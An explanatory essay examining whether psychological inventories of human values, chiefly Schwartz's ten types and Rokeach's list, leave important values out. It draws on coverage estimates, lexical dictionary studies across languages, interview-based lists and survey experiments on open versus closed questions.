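The question was about happiness. Honka and colleagues reply that whatever makes people happy must be important to them. This seems right, but something can be important to people without making them happy. Someone may care a great deal about keeping a promise to a dying parent without expecting it to make her happy, so she would have little reason to name it on this site.

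The respondents were also self-selected. Many probably came because they were interested in their own happiness. As a group they were more educated than the Finnish average, and 79% were women. Good's estimate assumes a random sample, so the 97.1% applies at best to further answers from the same sort of visitor.

### Values that the question never prompts

Suppose a psychologist shows Rokeach's 36 values to 2,000 people and asks each of them to pick five. All 36 will almost certainly be picked many times. Because no value will be picked just once, Good's formula will give a coverage of 100%, and Chao's corrected formula will add nothing to the total. Both formulas would do the same if she first deleted ten of the values.

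Open questions have a milder form of this problem. Good's and Chao's formulas estimate what more answers to the same question, from the same kind of people, would contain. A value matters in both only to the extent that someone might name it, so a value with no chance of being named has no effect on f₁ or f₂, however important it is to people. Similarly, someone who traps butterflies only by day can use his catch to estimate how many daytime species he has missed, but not how many species fly at night.

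People might never name something they value because they take it for granted, as many do with clean water until the supply fails. They may be embarrassed to admit that they want revenge or status, or they may have no word for what they care about. Some will also leave out a value because they don't think it is the kind of answer the researcher wants.

Asking different questions might reveal values that adding more respondents would not. A researcher could ask what people would refuse to give up for money, what they hope their children will care about, or what last made them angry on someone else's behalf. She could also look for values in a dictionary, as some psychologists have done, to depend less on what comes to mind in an interview. If she put the questions to comparable groups, she could count the values that came up in answer to only one question. If there were many, a sample coverage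 of 97% for any single question would be weak evidence that she had found most of what people value.

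## Do Schwartz's value types leave anything out?

Schwartz claimed that his ten types include every main type of value that people in different cultures recognise. Pointing out that his survey has no item for a particular value, such as punctuality, doesn't refute this. A critic would also have to show that punctual people have a motive outside the ten types, since Schwartz could otherwise put punctuality under conformity. That makes his claim more plausible than a claim to have listed every individual value, but also harder to test.

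### Schwartz's own tests

Schwartz's case is partly theoretical. He derived the types from three requirements that every human group has to meet, so no type should be missing if those requirements are complete and he derived everything that follows from them. But the requirements are too general to fix the number of types, and Schwartz and colleagues later based 19 values on the same three. A psychologist who thought people also need to find meaning in their lives could add a fourth requirement and derive an eleventh type.

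Schwartz also went through lists of values from different cultures and found that he could classify virtually every item under one of the ten types. He invited local researchers to add values they considered important in their culture but missing from his survey, and the added items correlated with the types they seemed to belong to. He also checked the circle for separate clusters of items and for stretches with no items, either of which could indicate a further type.

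In 1994, Schwartz wrote that the question of whether his ten value types are exhaustive "cannot be answered definitively" (quoted by de Wet and colleagues).

The invitation to local researchers is probably the best of these tests, because it gave other people a chance to prove Schwartz wrong. But they had to read his survey before deciding what was missing, and reading it may have influenced what they thought of as a value.

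### Every item gets a place on the map

Schwartz draws his circle with multidimensional scaling, a technique for turning correlations into a map. The researcher converts each correlation into a dissimilarity, for example by subtracting it from 1. Two items with a correlation of 0.6 then have a dissimilarity of 0.4, and two with a correlation of −0.2 have a dissimilarity of 1.2. A program then places the items on a flat surface so that, as far as possible, more dissimilar items are farther apart. Researchers call the remaining misfit "stress".

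The program gives every item a position. Even a question about how much people care about the colour of their curtains would probably fall within one of the ten types, because the types divide up the whole circle. So a new item's position within a type is weak evidence that it belongs there.

Schwartz's map of values can also hide differences because it has only two dimensions. A value could appear next to hedonism or security and still differ from its neighbor in some third respect. A gap in the circle would show that the list lacks a value combining the motives on either side, but not that it lacks a whole dimension.

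Hanel, Litzellachner and Maio (2018) express a similar reservation in *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models*. They think the filled circle may show that Schwartz's model is comprehensive, but only for two dimensions. They mapped his 19 values together with the six groups of values from a rival questionnaire. The stress was 0.25 with two dimensions, which is a poor fit, and fell to 0.16 with three and 0.11 with four. Fit is expected to improve with more dimensions, and the third mostly separated one questionnaire from the other, so Hanel and colleagues suspect that it reflects the wording of the questions. The results show that two dimensions left out a fair amount of what was in the answers, but they aren't good evidence that a kind of value is missing.

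### What the additions of 2012 imply

Schwartz's revision of his theory shows that a value type can include an item that its definition doesn't cover. In the older survey, "humble" and "accepting my portion in life" both counted towards tradition, although his definition of tradition covers keeping cultural and religious customs and doesn't mention humility. Schwartz and colleagues re-examined maps from 344 samples in 83 countries. They could separate humility from tradition consistently in the portrait survey, and in about 40% of the samples that had used the older survey. They concluded that humility was a distinct new value.

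In 1994, Schwartz's ten value types included humility under tradition, but a person's tradition score didn't show how much they valued humility. Someone who rates customs at 6 and humility at 2 has the same average, 4, as someone who does the reverse. Tradition also had the lowest internal consistency of the ten types, as one would expect of a scale that mixes two values.

Schwartz's theory covered face, the wish to protect one's public image, because his definition of power had always included status and prestige. But by his team's own account, none of the questionnaire's 40 portraits measured face.

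The additions of face and humility don't show that the circle as a whole was incomplete, because face lies between power and security, and humility lies on the border between the conservation values and the self-transcendence values. Health is harder to fit in. The older survey's health item is officially part of security, but in 45% of 255 samples it landed far from the other security items. Schwartz and colleagues suggested that health is another value, whose meaning varies between cultures. It still isn't one of their 19 values, although it was among the most common answers in the Finnish survey about happiness.

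### Spirituality as an eleventh type

In 1992 Schwartz tested 11 value types on 40 samples from 20 countries and could tell 10 of them apart in most samples. According to Hanel and colleagues, the eleventh, spirituality, did not form a distinct type. Its items, which included inner harmony and meaning in life, grouped with different values in different countries. Schwartz dropped it, though he granted that it may be important in many societies.

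Perhaps these items have no motive in common, and people who say they want inner harmony are seeking security in one country and independence in another. But the maps could look much the same if people everywhere wanted their lives to have ultimate meaning and found it in different things, such as religion, nature or their children. Schwartz's test can't distinguish between these two explanations.

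The same rule excludes inner harmony, love and true friendship from the scores, though hardly anyone would call them marginal. The survey still has items for all three, but Schwartz counts an item towards a type only if it lands in roughly the same region across samples, because he couldn't otherwise compare countries. In *Constructing Schwartz values framework using the Rokeach values survey*, Smallenbroek, Leijen and colleagues (2025) list where the rejected items had landed. Inner harmony and love each appeared with five different types, and true friendship with six. A value can therefore matter to people everywhere and still be excluded because it means different things to them.

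Smallenbroek and colleagues also describe religious and spiritual items as a separate dimension, citing Schwartz's 1992 article among other work. If that is right, a two-dimensional circle was poorly suited to detecting spirituality.

### Comparing the types with Rokeach's list

De Wet and colleagues tested Schwartz's types against Rokeach's values. They gave 453 social science students in Austria, Nigeria and South Africa the 21-portrait version of Schwartz's questionnaire, and had them rate Rokeach's values on a six-point scale instead of ranking them. They reasoned that if Schwartz's ten types are more comprehensive, the types should accommodate all of Rokeach's values and include something his list lacks.

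To check this, they used factor analysis, which groups items that people tend to rate alike. They first analysed the portraits, Rokeach's terminal values and his instrumental values separately, which gave six, six and three groups. They then averaged each student's ratings within each of these 15 groups and analysed the averages in the same way, which gave five broader groups.

Three of the five combined material from both questionnaires. One, which the team called "modern social democracy", came only from Schwartz's portraits. Another, "individuation", came only from Rokeach's values, six of which defined it: self-respect, wisdom, broadminded, independent, imaginative and courageous. So by the team's own standard, neither list was more comprehensive.

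De Wet and colleagues reply in Schwartz's defense that his longer questionnaires contain the six values. They expect that repeating the study with one of these questionnaires would accommodate all of Rokeach's values, and they give the closest matches.

| Rokeach's value | Closest item in the Schwartz Value Survey | Closest of the 40 portraits |
|---|---|---|
| Self-respect | Self-respect (belief in one's own worth) | Relying on oneself |
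| Wisdom | Wisdom (a mature understanding of life) | Understanding all sorts of things; promoting peace |
| Broadminded | Broadminded (tolerant of different ideas and beliefs) | Listening to people who are different |
| Independent | Independent (self-reliant, self-sufficient) | Making one's own decisions; being independent |
| Imaginative | Creativity (uniqueness, imagination) | Having new ideas, being creative |
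| Courageous | Daring (seeking adventure, risk) | Taking risks, seeking adventure |

However, the short version already has portraits about new ideas, making one's own decisions, listening to people who are different, and taking risks. If the longer questionnaires cover the last four values in the table, the short version does too, although it supposedly missed them. "Modern social democracy" is also supposed to be absent from Rokeach's list, but it rests partly on portraits about freedom and equality, and Rokeach lists both by name.

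The method probably explains much of this. The first step grouped "imaginative" with courage and broad-mindedness, and the portrait of a creative person with two portraits about excitement. The second step compared only the groups' averages, so it never compared "imaginative" directly with that portrait. The students also rated Rokeach's words for importance but Schwartz's portraits for resemblance to themselves, and answers in the same format tend to correlate simply because they share it.

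Two of the matches in the table are also weak. In the students' questionnaire, "courageous" means standing up for one's beliefs. Someone who testifies against her employer may be brave in this sense without any taste for adventure. Self-respect has an item in the Schwartz Value Survey, but it is another item that landed in different regions and doesn't count towards a type.

De Wet and colleagues acknowledge that the students don't represent their countries, let alone humanity, and that the comparison is relative. Even a perfect result would have shown only that the ten types cover Rokeach's list, which may itself be incomplete. The researchers also removed salvation from the list before they began, because they worried that students without a Protestant background might not relate to it or might think they were promoting a worldview. That is a fair reason, but salvation was the value most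 likely to bear on the question of spirituality.

### Building Schwartz's types out of Rokeach's values

Smallenbroek and colleagues wanted to study Schwartz's types using data from a representative Dutch panel that has rated Rokeach's values regularly since 2008. They matched most of Rokeach's values to one or more of Schwartz's types by meaning. They then mapped these values in ten random subsamples of the 6,768 people who had answered in 2008, and kept most of those that fell in the expected positions.

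They obtained scales for eight of the ten types. Nothing on Rokeach's list suited power or tradition, the two gaps Schwartz had complained about. "Recognition, status" looked like a candidate for power, but it grouped with achievement in all ten subsamples. This is reasonable evidence that Schwartz's types cover some values that Rokeach's list does not.

Of the eight scales, benevolence has the highest alpha, at 0.62, while self-direction has only 0.18, and hedonism and security consist of one item each. A scale can also leave out most of what people value about the type it is named after. The self-direction scale includes "creative" and "wisdom" but not "independent" or "freedom", which was grouped with universalism every time. Among Dutch people, self-direction comes fifth in importance on this scale but second on the 21 portraits, mainly because many of them identify with the portrait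 of someone who makes her own decisions.

Smallenbroek and colleagues were trying to make old data useful, so it made sense to discard items that didn't fit. But those items are the ones to examine for what the ten types leave out. Before drawing any maps, the researchers set aside six: the family, love and sexuality, salvation, happiness, cheerfulness and self-respect. They considered some of these too ambiguous and others not to be values, classing happiness, for instance, as a concept or an emotion. They rejected five more after seeing the maps, and the scales they recommend include only 20 of the 36 items.

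Some of these decisions are easy to defend. The Dutch translation of "family security" was just "the family", so a rating of it could mean almost anything. But together, the decisions show how much whether the ten types seem complete depends on how "value" is defined. For example, the types can leave out happiness and still seem complete if happiness isn't counted as a value.

### Whether rival inventories predict more

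Another way to look for missing values is to test whether adding a rival questionnaire to Schwartz's improves predictions of what people do. It should if the rival includes something important that Schwartz's lacks.

Hanel and colleagues tried this with seven inventories and 271 psychology students at Cardiff University. They had to drop four of the seven, mostly because the answers were too inconsistent. That left Schwartz's 19 values, the Brazilian psychologist Valdiney Gouveia's 18 values in six groups, and a task in which people divide points between themselves and a stranger. They used these to predict how often students said they helped others, how good their mental health was, and how often they did things like turning off unused lights. The table shows what share of the variation between students each set of scores explains, adjusted for the number of scores in the set.

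| What the students reported | Schwartz | Gouveia | Dividing points | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helping others | 14% | 6% | Under 1% | 15% |
| Mental health | 16% | 3% | Under 1% | 17% |
| Environmental behaviour | 23% | 8% | 2% | 25% |

Once Schwartz's values were included, the other two sets of values added almost nothing to the prediction of behaviour. Both added a little in a second analysis, which used only the scores that correlated with the behaviour being predicted. For example, Gouveia's group of beauty, knowledge and maturity improved the prediction of helping.

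This is decent evidence that Gouveia's list has little that Schwartz's lacks, at least for these three outcomes. But Schwartz's portraits had an advantage, because an item about caring for nature is close in meaning to questions about environmental behaviour. The study also left out the most promising rival, the old theoretical and aesthetic orientations that Allport and Vernon took from Spranger. Hanel and colleagues consider these more distinct from Schwartz's values than the other inventories are, but the questionnaire for them was one of the four they had to discard. None of the outcomes concerned art or learning anyway.

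Beckers, Siegers and Kuntz (2012), in *Congruence and Performance of Value Concepts in Social Research*, compared Schwartz's values with two political science scales in a German online panel of 762 people. One scale measures postmaterialism, a preference for goals such as free speech over economic and physical security, and the other measures "self-expression values". Schwartz's values were better overall at explaining attitudes to foreigners, sexual morality and end-of-life decisions. But Hanel and colleagues cite a 2013 study in which postmaterialism and related values predicted outcomes including church attendance and life satisfaction more consistently than Schwartz's ten types did.

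In the German data, neither political scale correlated with any of Schwartz's values at more than 0.4. Much of the variation in each scale is therefore not shared with any single value, but this doesn't necessarily mean that Schwartz's list is missing a value. The self-expression scale, for example, includes questions about whether divorce and abortion can be justified, and by Schwartz's definition the answers are attitudes rather than values.

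### Overlap between lists with a common ancestor

When many researchers' lists contain the same values, they might seem to have found the main ones. In *Developing a Meta-Inventory of Human Values* (2010), Cheng and Fleischmann merged 12 inventories, including Rokeach's, Schwartz's and several for managers. They identified 48 concepts and kept the 16 that appeared in at least five inventories. Freedom and helpfulness appeared most often, in nine inventories each.

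Cheng and Fleischmann wanted a short list for labelling texts, and 16 categories are easier to handle than 56. But their merger gives odd results when used to test Schwartz's types. Pleasure, power, obedience and respect for tradition each got fewer than the five votes needed, although each is close to the core of one of his types. Spirituality just qualified, but its five votes include "religion" from one list and "inner harmony" from another. Schwartz had dropped spirituality because its meaning varied in this way, and Cheng and Fleischmann counted the different meanings as agreement. They also put Rokeach's "salvation" under helpfulness, which again shows that an analyst who wants to can fit almost any value into a category.

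The votes aren't independent either. The first versions of Schwartz's survey included all of Rokeach's items, and a third inventory, the List of Values from consumer research, drew on Rokeach's terminal values. If these three lists counted as one vote, security would fall from five votes to three, and competence and spirituality from five to four, so none of these values would qualify.

Suppose two researchers independently list 30 values each and have 15 in common. The second researcher found half of the first one's values, so she has probably found about half of all there are, which suggests a total of 60. Together they have named 45, so about 15 are missing. Now suppose she instead started from the first list, kept 24 of its values and added 6 of her own. The same calculation gives a total of 37 or 38, of which they have named 36. Her copying makes it look as though only one or two values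 are missing.

The 12 inventories overlap less than one might expect given their common ancestry. Two thirds of the concepts appeared in fewer than five of them. Cheng and Fleischmann quote Geert Hofstede, a Dutch researcher on national cultures, who complained in 1980 that "the universe of all human values is not defined" and that each author makes a subjective selection from it. The overlap between two selections helps show what both have missed only if their authors worked independently, for instance if one used a dictionary in one language and the other used interviews in another.

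## What turns up when values are gathered without a standard list?

Some psychologists have collected value words from the dictionary instead of adapting Rokeach's list. Their method, the lexical approach, comes from research on personality traits. It assumes, as the American psychologist Lewis Goldberg argued in 1981, that people coin words for the differences between individuals that matter most in daily life. If this also holds for values, psychologists can find the important ones by asking people how much each value guides them and using factor analysis to group the words that people rate alike.

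Other researchers have built lists of values from interviews, from open questions about work and success, or from the judgement of scholars in another culture. These lists are all at least partly independent of Rokeach's and Schwartz's, so they are better evidence of gaps than inventories that borrowed from one another.

### From 31,428 Spanish words to seven factors

Psychologists in Spain began with a database of 31,428 common Spanish words and reduced it in five steps.

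| Step | Who decided | Words left |
|---|---|---|
| Remove words unrelated to human behaviour or thought | One researcher | 9,762 |
| Remove words that clearly don't describe values | The same researcher | 2,356 |
| Remove words that every judge rejects as a value | Three judges | 952 |
| Remove words with an average rating below 3 out of 5 as a value | Eight judges | 650 |
| Remove synonyms | Two judges | 566 |

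The researchers still made choices at every step, although the approach is meant to make the list depend less on a theorist's choices. One person removed 29,072 words, more than nine tenths of the total, before anyone else judged them. Most were presumably easy cases, such as names of physical objects, but that person also removed words with negative connotations, probably including "revenge". The database also excluded words of more than 12 letters, on the grounds that most people don't use or understand them. That rule excludes *independencia* and *responsabilidad*, the ordinary Spanish words for independence and responsibility, although *autonomía* and *responsable* are short enough.

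The team then asked 532 university students to rate all 566 words from 1 to 5 by how much each value guided them, which took about an hour. Nearly four fifths were women, and most were studying psychology or teaching. Principal component analysis, a close relative of factor analysis, reduced the ratings to seven factors. The usual statistical criteria allowed anywhere from five to ten, but the researchers stopped at seven because some of the further factors made no sense to them and didn't resemble any from earlier studies. This is a sensible guard against reading meaning into noise, but it also makes the analysis more likely to miss an unfamiliar kind of value.

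The last column of the next table shows how stable each factor is. The researchers split the words at random into two halves and compared the factors from each half. A score of 1 means a perfect match.

| Spanish factor | Typical content | Closest of Schwartz's types | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social recognition | Success, power, fame, beauty | Power, achievement | 0.95 |
| Competence | Knowledge, intelligence, efficiency | Universalism | 0.92 |
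| Benevolence | Compassion, civic-mindedness, religion | Benevolence | 0.85 |
| Love and happiness | Affection, friendship, fun | Hedonism | 0.85 |
| Equilibrium | Calm, moderation, good sense | No close match | 0.74 |
| Family | Married life, children, home, a secure job | No close match | 0.70 |
| Idealism | Ecology, activism, nationalism | Universalism (moderate) | 0.67 |

The first four factors correlate highly with Schwartz's types but group values differently. The love and happiness factor, for example, combines love and friendship, which Schwartz counts as benevolence, with pleasure, which is far from benevolence on his circle. The idealism factor combines protecting nature, which he would place under universalism, with nationalism, which he would place under security.

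The equilibrium, family and idealism factors match Schwartz's types least well, but they are also the least stable, so the evidence for new kinds of value is weaker than the evidence for familiar ones. Some of the mismatch may also come from the researchers' choice of words, because they scored Schwartz's types using 88 words from their own list instead of his questionnaire.

They also used all of Schwartz's types together to predict each Spanish factor, and they reported that the types failed to fully cover only equilibrium. Family matches no single type, but a combination of types seems to capture much of it, so equilibrium is the better candidate for a value missing from his types. Equilibrium resembles inner harmony, which Schwartz's survey includes but does not score, and mental balance was also a common answer in the Finnish survey.

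### Why a value with few words disappears

Principal component analysis favours values that have many words. It first rescales the ratings of each word to a variance of 1, so the 566 Spanish words have a total variance of 566. Suppose that m of these words correlate at r with one another and not at all with the rest. Their sum has a variance of m + m(m − 1)r. The analysis divides this by m, so that large groups don't win merely by adding up more words, which leaves

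1 + (m − 1)r

The seventh-largest component in the Spanish data had a variance of 8.2 before the researchers rotated the factors to make them easier to interpret. If every pair of words in a group correlates at r = 0.3, 5 words produce a component with a variance of 2.2, 10 words produce one of 3.7, and it takes 25 words to reach 8.2.

A value with only five words would therefore not get its own factor, even if many people would give up almost anything else for it. It would be part of the 65.5% of the variance that the seven factors leave unexplained, along with random error and variance specific to single words. Goldberg's assumption implies that an important value has a word, but at this level of correlation a value needs a couple of dozen to form a factor. Removing synonyms makes a separate factor even less likely, because it shrinks the groups of closely related words.

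A value that everyone holds can also disappear. If all 532 students rated honesty 5, the ratings couldn't correlate with anything because they wouldn't vary. Rokeach's group got much the same effect from its rule of dropping values that nearly everyone ranked high.

### What changes from one language to the next

Researchers in Estonia were the first to apply the lexical approach to values, in 2002. Studies in other languages followed, with different numbers of words and factors.

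| Language | Words rated | People | Factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonian (2002) | 78, chosen from 560 | 294 | Benevolence, self-enhancement, broadmindedness, hedonism, conservatism, self-realization |
| German, in Austria (2003) | 383 nouns and 299 adjectives | 456 | Intellectualism, balance, conservatism, salvation, profit |
| Dutch (2008) | 641, chosen from 4,659 | 634 | Eight, including benevolence, competence, spirituality, status and comfort, and family and tradition |
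| Spanish (2011) | 566, chosen from 31,428 | 532 | The seven above |

Wealth, status and success formed a factor in all four languages, named "self-enhancement", "profit", "status and comfort" and "social recognition". Benevolence formed a separate factor in three. This is good evidence for Schwartz's power, achievement and benevolence types, since nobody built those types into the word lists. A broadmindedness factor appeared only in Estonian. The Estonian researchers found that Schwartz's survey barely predicted some of their factors, although the broad structure fitted his two axes.

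Religious values group less consistently. The Austrian study has a factor called salvation, but in Spain religious words were grouped under benevolence, with compassion and good manners. The Dutch spirituality factor correlated with Spanish idealism, which is largely about politics and nature. This variation fits Schwartz's reason for leaving spirituality out of his list.

Factors with similar names can also differ in content. The Austrian factors together, including "balance", predicted the Spanish factor "equilibrium" only moderately well. The number of factors is not a reliable basis for comparison either, because the researchers chose different numbers of words and used different rules for deciding when to stop adding factors.

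*German-Dutch Comparison of Factors of Psycholexically Derived Values* compares two of these lists, one with 641 Dutch value words and the other with 496 German ones. Using the 168 that the lists share, it finds the same five factors by several methods. A Dutch word without a German partner is often just another name for a value that both languages have. Treating the lists as independent samples of a single set of values would therefore seriously overestimate what is missing. It would give a total of 641 × 496/168, or about 1,890, of which the lists contain only 969.

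Wilkowski, Fetterman and colleagues also applied the method to English words for goals in *Lexical Derivation of the PINT Taxonomy of Goals* (2020), and found four broad groups: prominence, inclusiveness, negativity prevention and tradition. Five of their studies, with 1,396 people in total, supported these groups on a shortened scale. Prominence looks much like power and achievement, inclusiveness looks like part of universalism, and tradition has the same name in both systems. Negativity prevention has no obvious single counterpart, though security and conformity both involve avoiding trouble. The comparison is loose because many goals, such as finishing a thesis by June, aren't values.

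### Schwartz's answer to the dictionaries

In 2016, the Dutch psychologist Boele De Raad and his colleagues compared the value words of the Netherlands, Austria and Spain. They thought this lexical approach could avoid the problems of starting from a theory, and gave aesthetics as an example of what Schwartz's types underrepresent.

Schwartz, in *Theory-driven versus lexical approaches to value structures*, replied that their own results had a more surprising gap, since none of their components was about security. The only word that referred directly to security came 43rd in a component about competence and self-realization. Yet people who feel threatened put security ahead of almost everything else, and right-wing politicians appeal to it constantly.

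This objection is strong because a long list of words can produce a summary that leaves out a central value. In Spain, the list included words for a secure job and a stable income, but they ended up in the family factor. The vocabulary therefore covered at least some of security, even though no factor was named for it.

Schwartz was less worried about aesthetics. He had invited researchers in 20 countries to extend his survey, and none had mentioned it. In the three-country comparison, the word "aesthetics" belonged with comfort and consumption, under status and prestige. The Spanish students similarly grouped beauty with fame. But these groupings probably reflect wanting to look good more than caring for music or painting, and there may have been too few words for those to form a group.

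He also pointed out that comparing languages brings back the problem that the dictionaries were supposed to solve. To measure the three countries on the same scales, De Raad's group used 139 words with equivalents in all three languages, which meant discarding most of the words peculiar to each. The individual countries had produced 15 distinctive values between them, and for five of these no single shared component accounted for half of the variance. It is hard to preserve what is distinctive about each language while measuring all of them with one instrument.

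Schwartz's broader defence was that his theory aimed to describe a circle on which any value people name has a place, not to list every value word. Data from an inventory based on Estonian words reproduced the circle, which is fair evidence that its order does not depend on Schwartz's own items. In Spain, however, his types were thinly represented in two quarters of the researchers' map, and one axis ran from intellectual to emotional values. Schwartz suggested that a sphere would probably be more accurate than a circle, and that researchers might be looking at it from different angles. A sphere would add a third dimension, which his flat maps can hide.

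De Raad, Timmerman and colleagues (2017), in *The Psycho-Lexical Approach in Exploring the Field of Values*, answered each of Schwartz's points and defended their method's ability to cover the domain. The two sides partly mean different things by coverage. De Raad's group wants to capture the values that speakers of a language distinguish, while Schwartz wants each value to have a place in a common structure.

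### Lists from interviews and from Chinese scholars

In Australia, Braithwaite and Law (1985) compared Rokeach's list with values that people had mentioned in interviews. Most of those values were already on the list, and they gave it qualified support. The list was weakest on physical well-being and individual rights, and it had nothing on being thrifty or carefree.

Finns often named health, which fits awkwardly into Schwartz's types, so physical well-being is hard to dismiss as a quirk of the interviews. The gap over rights is more surprising because Rokeach's list includes freedom and equality. But someone can value her own freedom without caring much about a stranger's right to a fair trial.

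Thrift turned up again two years later in a study that started from Chinese culture. Michael Bond, a psychologist in Hong Kong, led an international group called the Chinese Culture Connection. The group asked Chinese scholars which values were most basic in their culture, turned the answers into a 40-item survey, and gave it to students in 22 countries. They wanted to know whether a list with a Chinese bias would yield the same four dimensions of national culture that Geert Hofstede had derived from a questionnaire for IBM employees.

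Three of the four Chinese dimensions were related to Hofstede's, but the fourth, "Confucian work dynamism", was not. It set persistence and thrift against respect for tradition and protecting one's face, and countries that scored high on it tended to have had faster economic growth. Hofstede later added it to his system as a fifth dimension, long-term orientation. The Chinese survey had a gap too, since none of its dimensions corresponded to Hofstede's uncertainty avoidance, which concerns how threatened people feel by ambiguity.

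The two lists were developed separately, and each covered something the other lacked. This is strong evidence that Hofstede's questionnaire was incomplete. It is weaker evidence about individuals, because the analysis compared the averages of 22 countries. A country's students can rate both thrift and persistence highly on average even if the students who value thrift most are not the ones who value persistence most.

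### An extra type in Istanbul

In *Integrating Turkish Work and Achievement Goals With Schwartz's Human Values*, Tevrüz, Turgut and Çinko (2015) tested Schwartz's circle with items from open questions. In earlier studies, 239 students and working people had said why people work, and 142 students and parents had said what it means to be successful. Removing overlapping answers left 79 goals for work and 75 for success. Large samples rated these goals, and factor analysis reduced them to 12 groups for work and 11 for success. The researchers turned the groups into 23 short portraits of people in the style of Schwartz's questionnaire, leaving out happiness and splitting one group in two.

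They then gave 593 students at six universities in Istanbul these portraits and one for each of Schwartz's ten types. On a two-dimensional map, Schwartz's portraits fell in roughly the expected order and the Turkish ones spread out among them, but another type of value appeared at the openness-to-change end. Some of its items were about thinking for oneself, which is part of self-direction, but others were not. When the team mapped the Turkish items alone, that end included enthusiasm, staying busy, practising the profession one wants, and using one's abilities to the full.

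Tevrüz and colleagues connect these items with intrinsic motivation, which means doing something because the activity itself is satisfying. They think the need for self-enrichment behind it has no direct counterpart in the three requirements from which Schwartz derived his value types. Schwartz did trace self-direction partly to a need for mastery, which seems close to self-enrichment. But a person can be absorbed in work that someone else has chosen for her, so self-direction isn't the same as intrinsic motivation.

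The study is suggestive at most. It used only one portrait for each of Schwartz's types, which is a poor basis for deciding where a type ends. Questions about work and success also naturally lead people to talk about effort, enthusiasm and careers more than the welfare of strangers. None of the Turkish items ended up close to universalism, so Schwartz's list included at least one kind of value that these open questions barely elicited.

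The same students gave openness to change and conservation similar priority, although the theory puts them at opposite ends of an axis. Within the conservation region, four Turkish items formed their own small area: setting up a family, living an orderly life, the welfare of one's children and the well-being of the family. Family also had its own factor in Spain and shared one with tradition in the Netherlands. It would be hard to separate from "loved ones" in the Finnish answers.

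### Words are not values

The lexical studies all treat a rating of a word as a rating of a value. Gibbins and Walker tested a similar assumption in *Multiple interpretations of the rokeach value survey*. They gave 71 people several interpretations of each of Rokeach's 18 terminal values and asked which ones matched what they had been thinking when they filled in the survey. The interpretations varied, and for every value but one they fell into more than one group. A list can therefore include a word for a value without measuring that value clearly. Gibbins and Walker suspected that Rokeach's items seemed independent of one another because each measured its value so badly.

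Some values have no single-word name. The Dutch researchers' list of 641 words had no direct synonym for 25 of the terms in Schwartz's survey, so they had to add these before comparing the two. Several of Schwartz's items are phrases, such as "accepting my portion in life", that nobody would expect to find in a dictionary. Someone may want to die in the village where she was born, or to leave a piece of land better than she found it. She can explain either wish in a sentence, but a researcher who extracts single words will at best record "home" or "nature".

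Psychologists also use word lists to detect values in what people write. *Development and validation of the Personal Values Dictionary* (Ponizovskiy, Ardag and colleagues, 2020) assigned over 1,000 English words to Schwartz's ten value types, using texts by more than 180,000 people to refine the list. A program counts how often a writer uses the words for each type. Although this method is also called lexical, it starts with the types, whereas the lexical approach derives them from words. The dictionary cannot show that a type is missing from Schwartz's list, because even someone who wrote about thrift every day would get no thrift score.

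Word counts are also a rather weak guide to the values that people report. Fischer, Karl and colleagues (2022) summarise the earlier results in *Opportunities and Challenges of Extracting Values in Autobiographical Narratives*. In essays where people described their own values, word counts for a value type correlated with questionnaire scores at 0.12 to 0.31 where the relationship was significant. For Facebook updates, the range was 0.10 to 0.16. Fischer and colleagues then asked people to write about episodes from their lives and found average correlations of 0.07 in one study and 0.12 in another. When people instead made up stories in response to ambiguous material, the average was 0.01.

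The topic of the life stories probably explains part of this. Achievement was more prominent in the stories than in the questionnaires, as one would expect when people write about a great challenge they have faced. Someone who describes passing an exam will use words about success even if she cares far more about her friends. Benevolence still came first in both, so the word counts can recover a group's broad ranking of values, but they are a poor guide to an individual's.

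In *From Affect to Values*, Chen and Ye (2025) adapted the dictionary to Chinese. They had GPT-4 propose up to five translations for each English word, and a human translator corrected the results. The translator also removed undesirable words, such as "violence", and words for emotions, traits and social roles, including "democrats". Volunteers then rated how well each of the remaining 1,938 words fitted its assigned type, and the researchers kept the 1,033 that scored above the mean. They later added Chinese words to make the dictionary less dependent on English. The rating step selects words for how typical they are of Schwartz's types, so it tends to discard words that fall between two types or belong to none.

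Chen and Ye used the dictionary to study whether feelings affect values, partly in posts by 14,020 social media users during the COVID-19 pandemic. People with more positive feelings tended to prioritize openness to change and self-transcendence, while the pattern for conservation and self-enhancement was less clear. If mood affects which values people write about, researchers may find different values in texts from a frightening year than in texts the same people wrote in a calm one.

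## How do the options on offer change the answers?

The options in a survey can affect which values people seem to hold. In 2021 the General Social Survey, a long-running poll of American adults, asked which of five things is most important for a child to learn. According to Demo Memo's *What Should Children Learn?* (2022), 46.7% chose thinking for oneself, ahead of working hard (25.4%), helping others (21.0%), obeying (5.8%) and being popular (1.1%).

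Honesty wasn't one of the five options. When the same survey gave parents a list of 13 qualities in 1980, honesty came first by a wide margin. *The Measurement of Values for Children* reports that 66% of the parents who had to pick three qualities included it. Pew Research Center (2014) used a list of 12 qualities that also left out honesty, and being responsible came first. The polls also differed in wording, respondents and year, so the lists may not explain the whole difference, but only one of the three lists let people choose honesty.

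### The same question with and without a list

Researchers can isolate the effect of a list by splitting a sample at random and giving each part a different version of the question. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser, American survey researchers, published several experiments of this kind in 1979. In one, some people said in their own words what they would most prefer in a job, while others chose from a card with five options. *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* (Kalton and Schuman, 1982) gives the results.

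| What people most prefer in a job | Chose it from the card | Said it in their own words |
|---|---|---|
| High income | 12.4% | Almost the same |
| No danger of being fired | 7.2% | Almost the same |
| Short hours, free time | 3.0% | Somewhat lower |
| Chances for advancement | 17.2% | 1.8% |
| Important work, a feeling of accomplishment | 59.1% | 21.3% ("stimulating work") |
| Satisfaction, liking the job | Not on the card | 17.0% |
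| Pleasant or enjoyable work | Not on the card | 15.4% |
| Work conditions | Not on the card | 14.9% |

Nearly 60% of the answers people gave in their own words fell outside the five options, but only 1% of the people given a card listing those options gave an answer that wasn't on it.

Wording may explain some of this. Stimulating work, satisfaction and enjoyable work add up to 53.7% of the open answers, close to the 59.1% who chose accomplishment from the card. Many people may have picked accomplishment as the closest match for what they would have said in their own words. Advancement is harder to explain this way, because almost ten times as many people chose it from the card as volunteered it. Seeing it on the card probably reminded them of it or made it seem like a better answer.

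Schuman and Presser tried to fix this in two further experiments by building the list from what people said, though they also wanted to keep options that mattered to the theory behind the question. The new list still covered only 58% of the open answers, and the open and closed formats still gave different percentages for the categories they shared.

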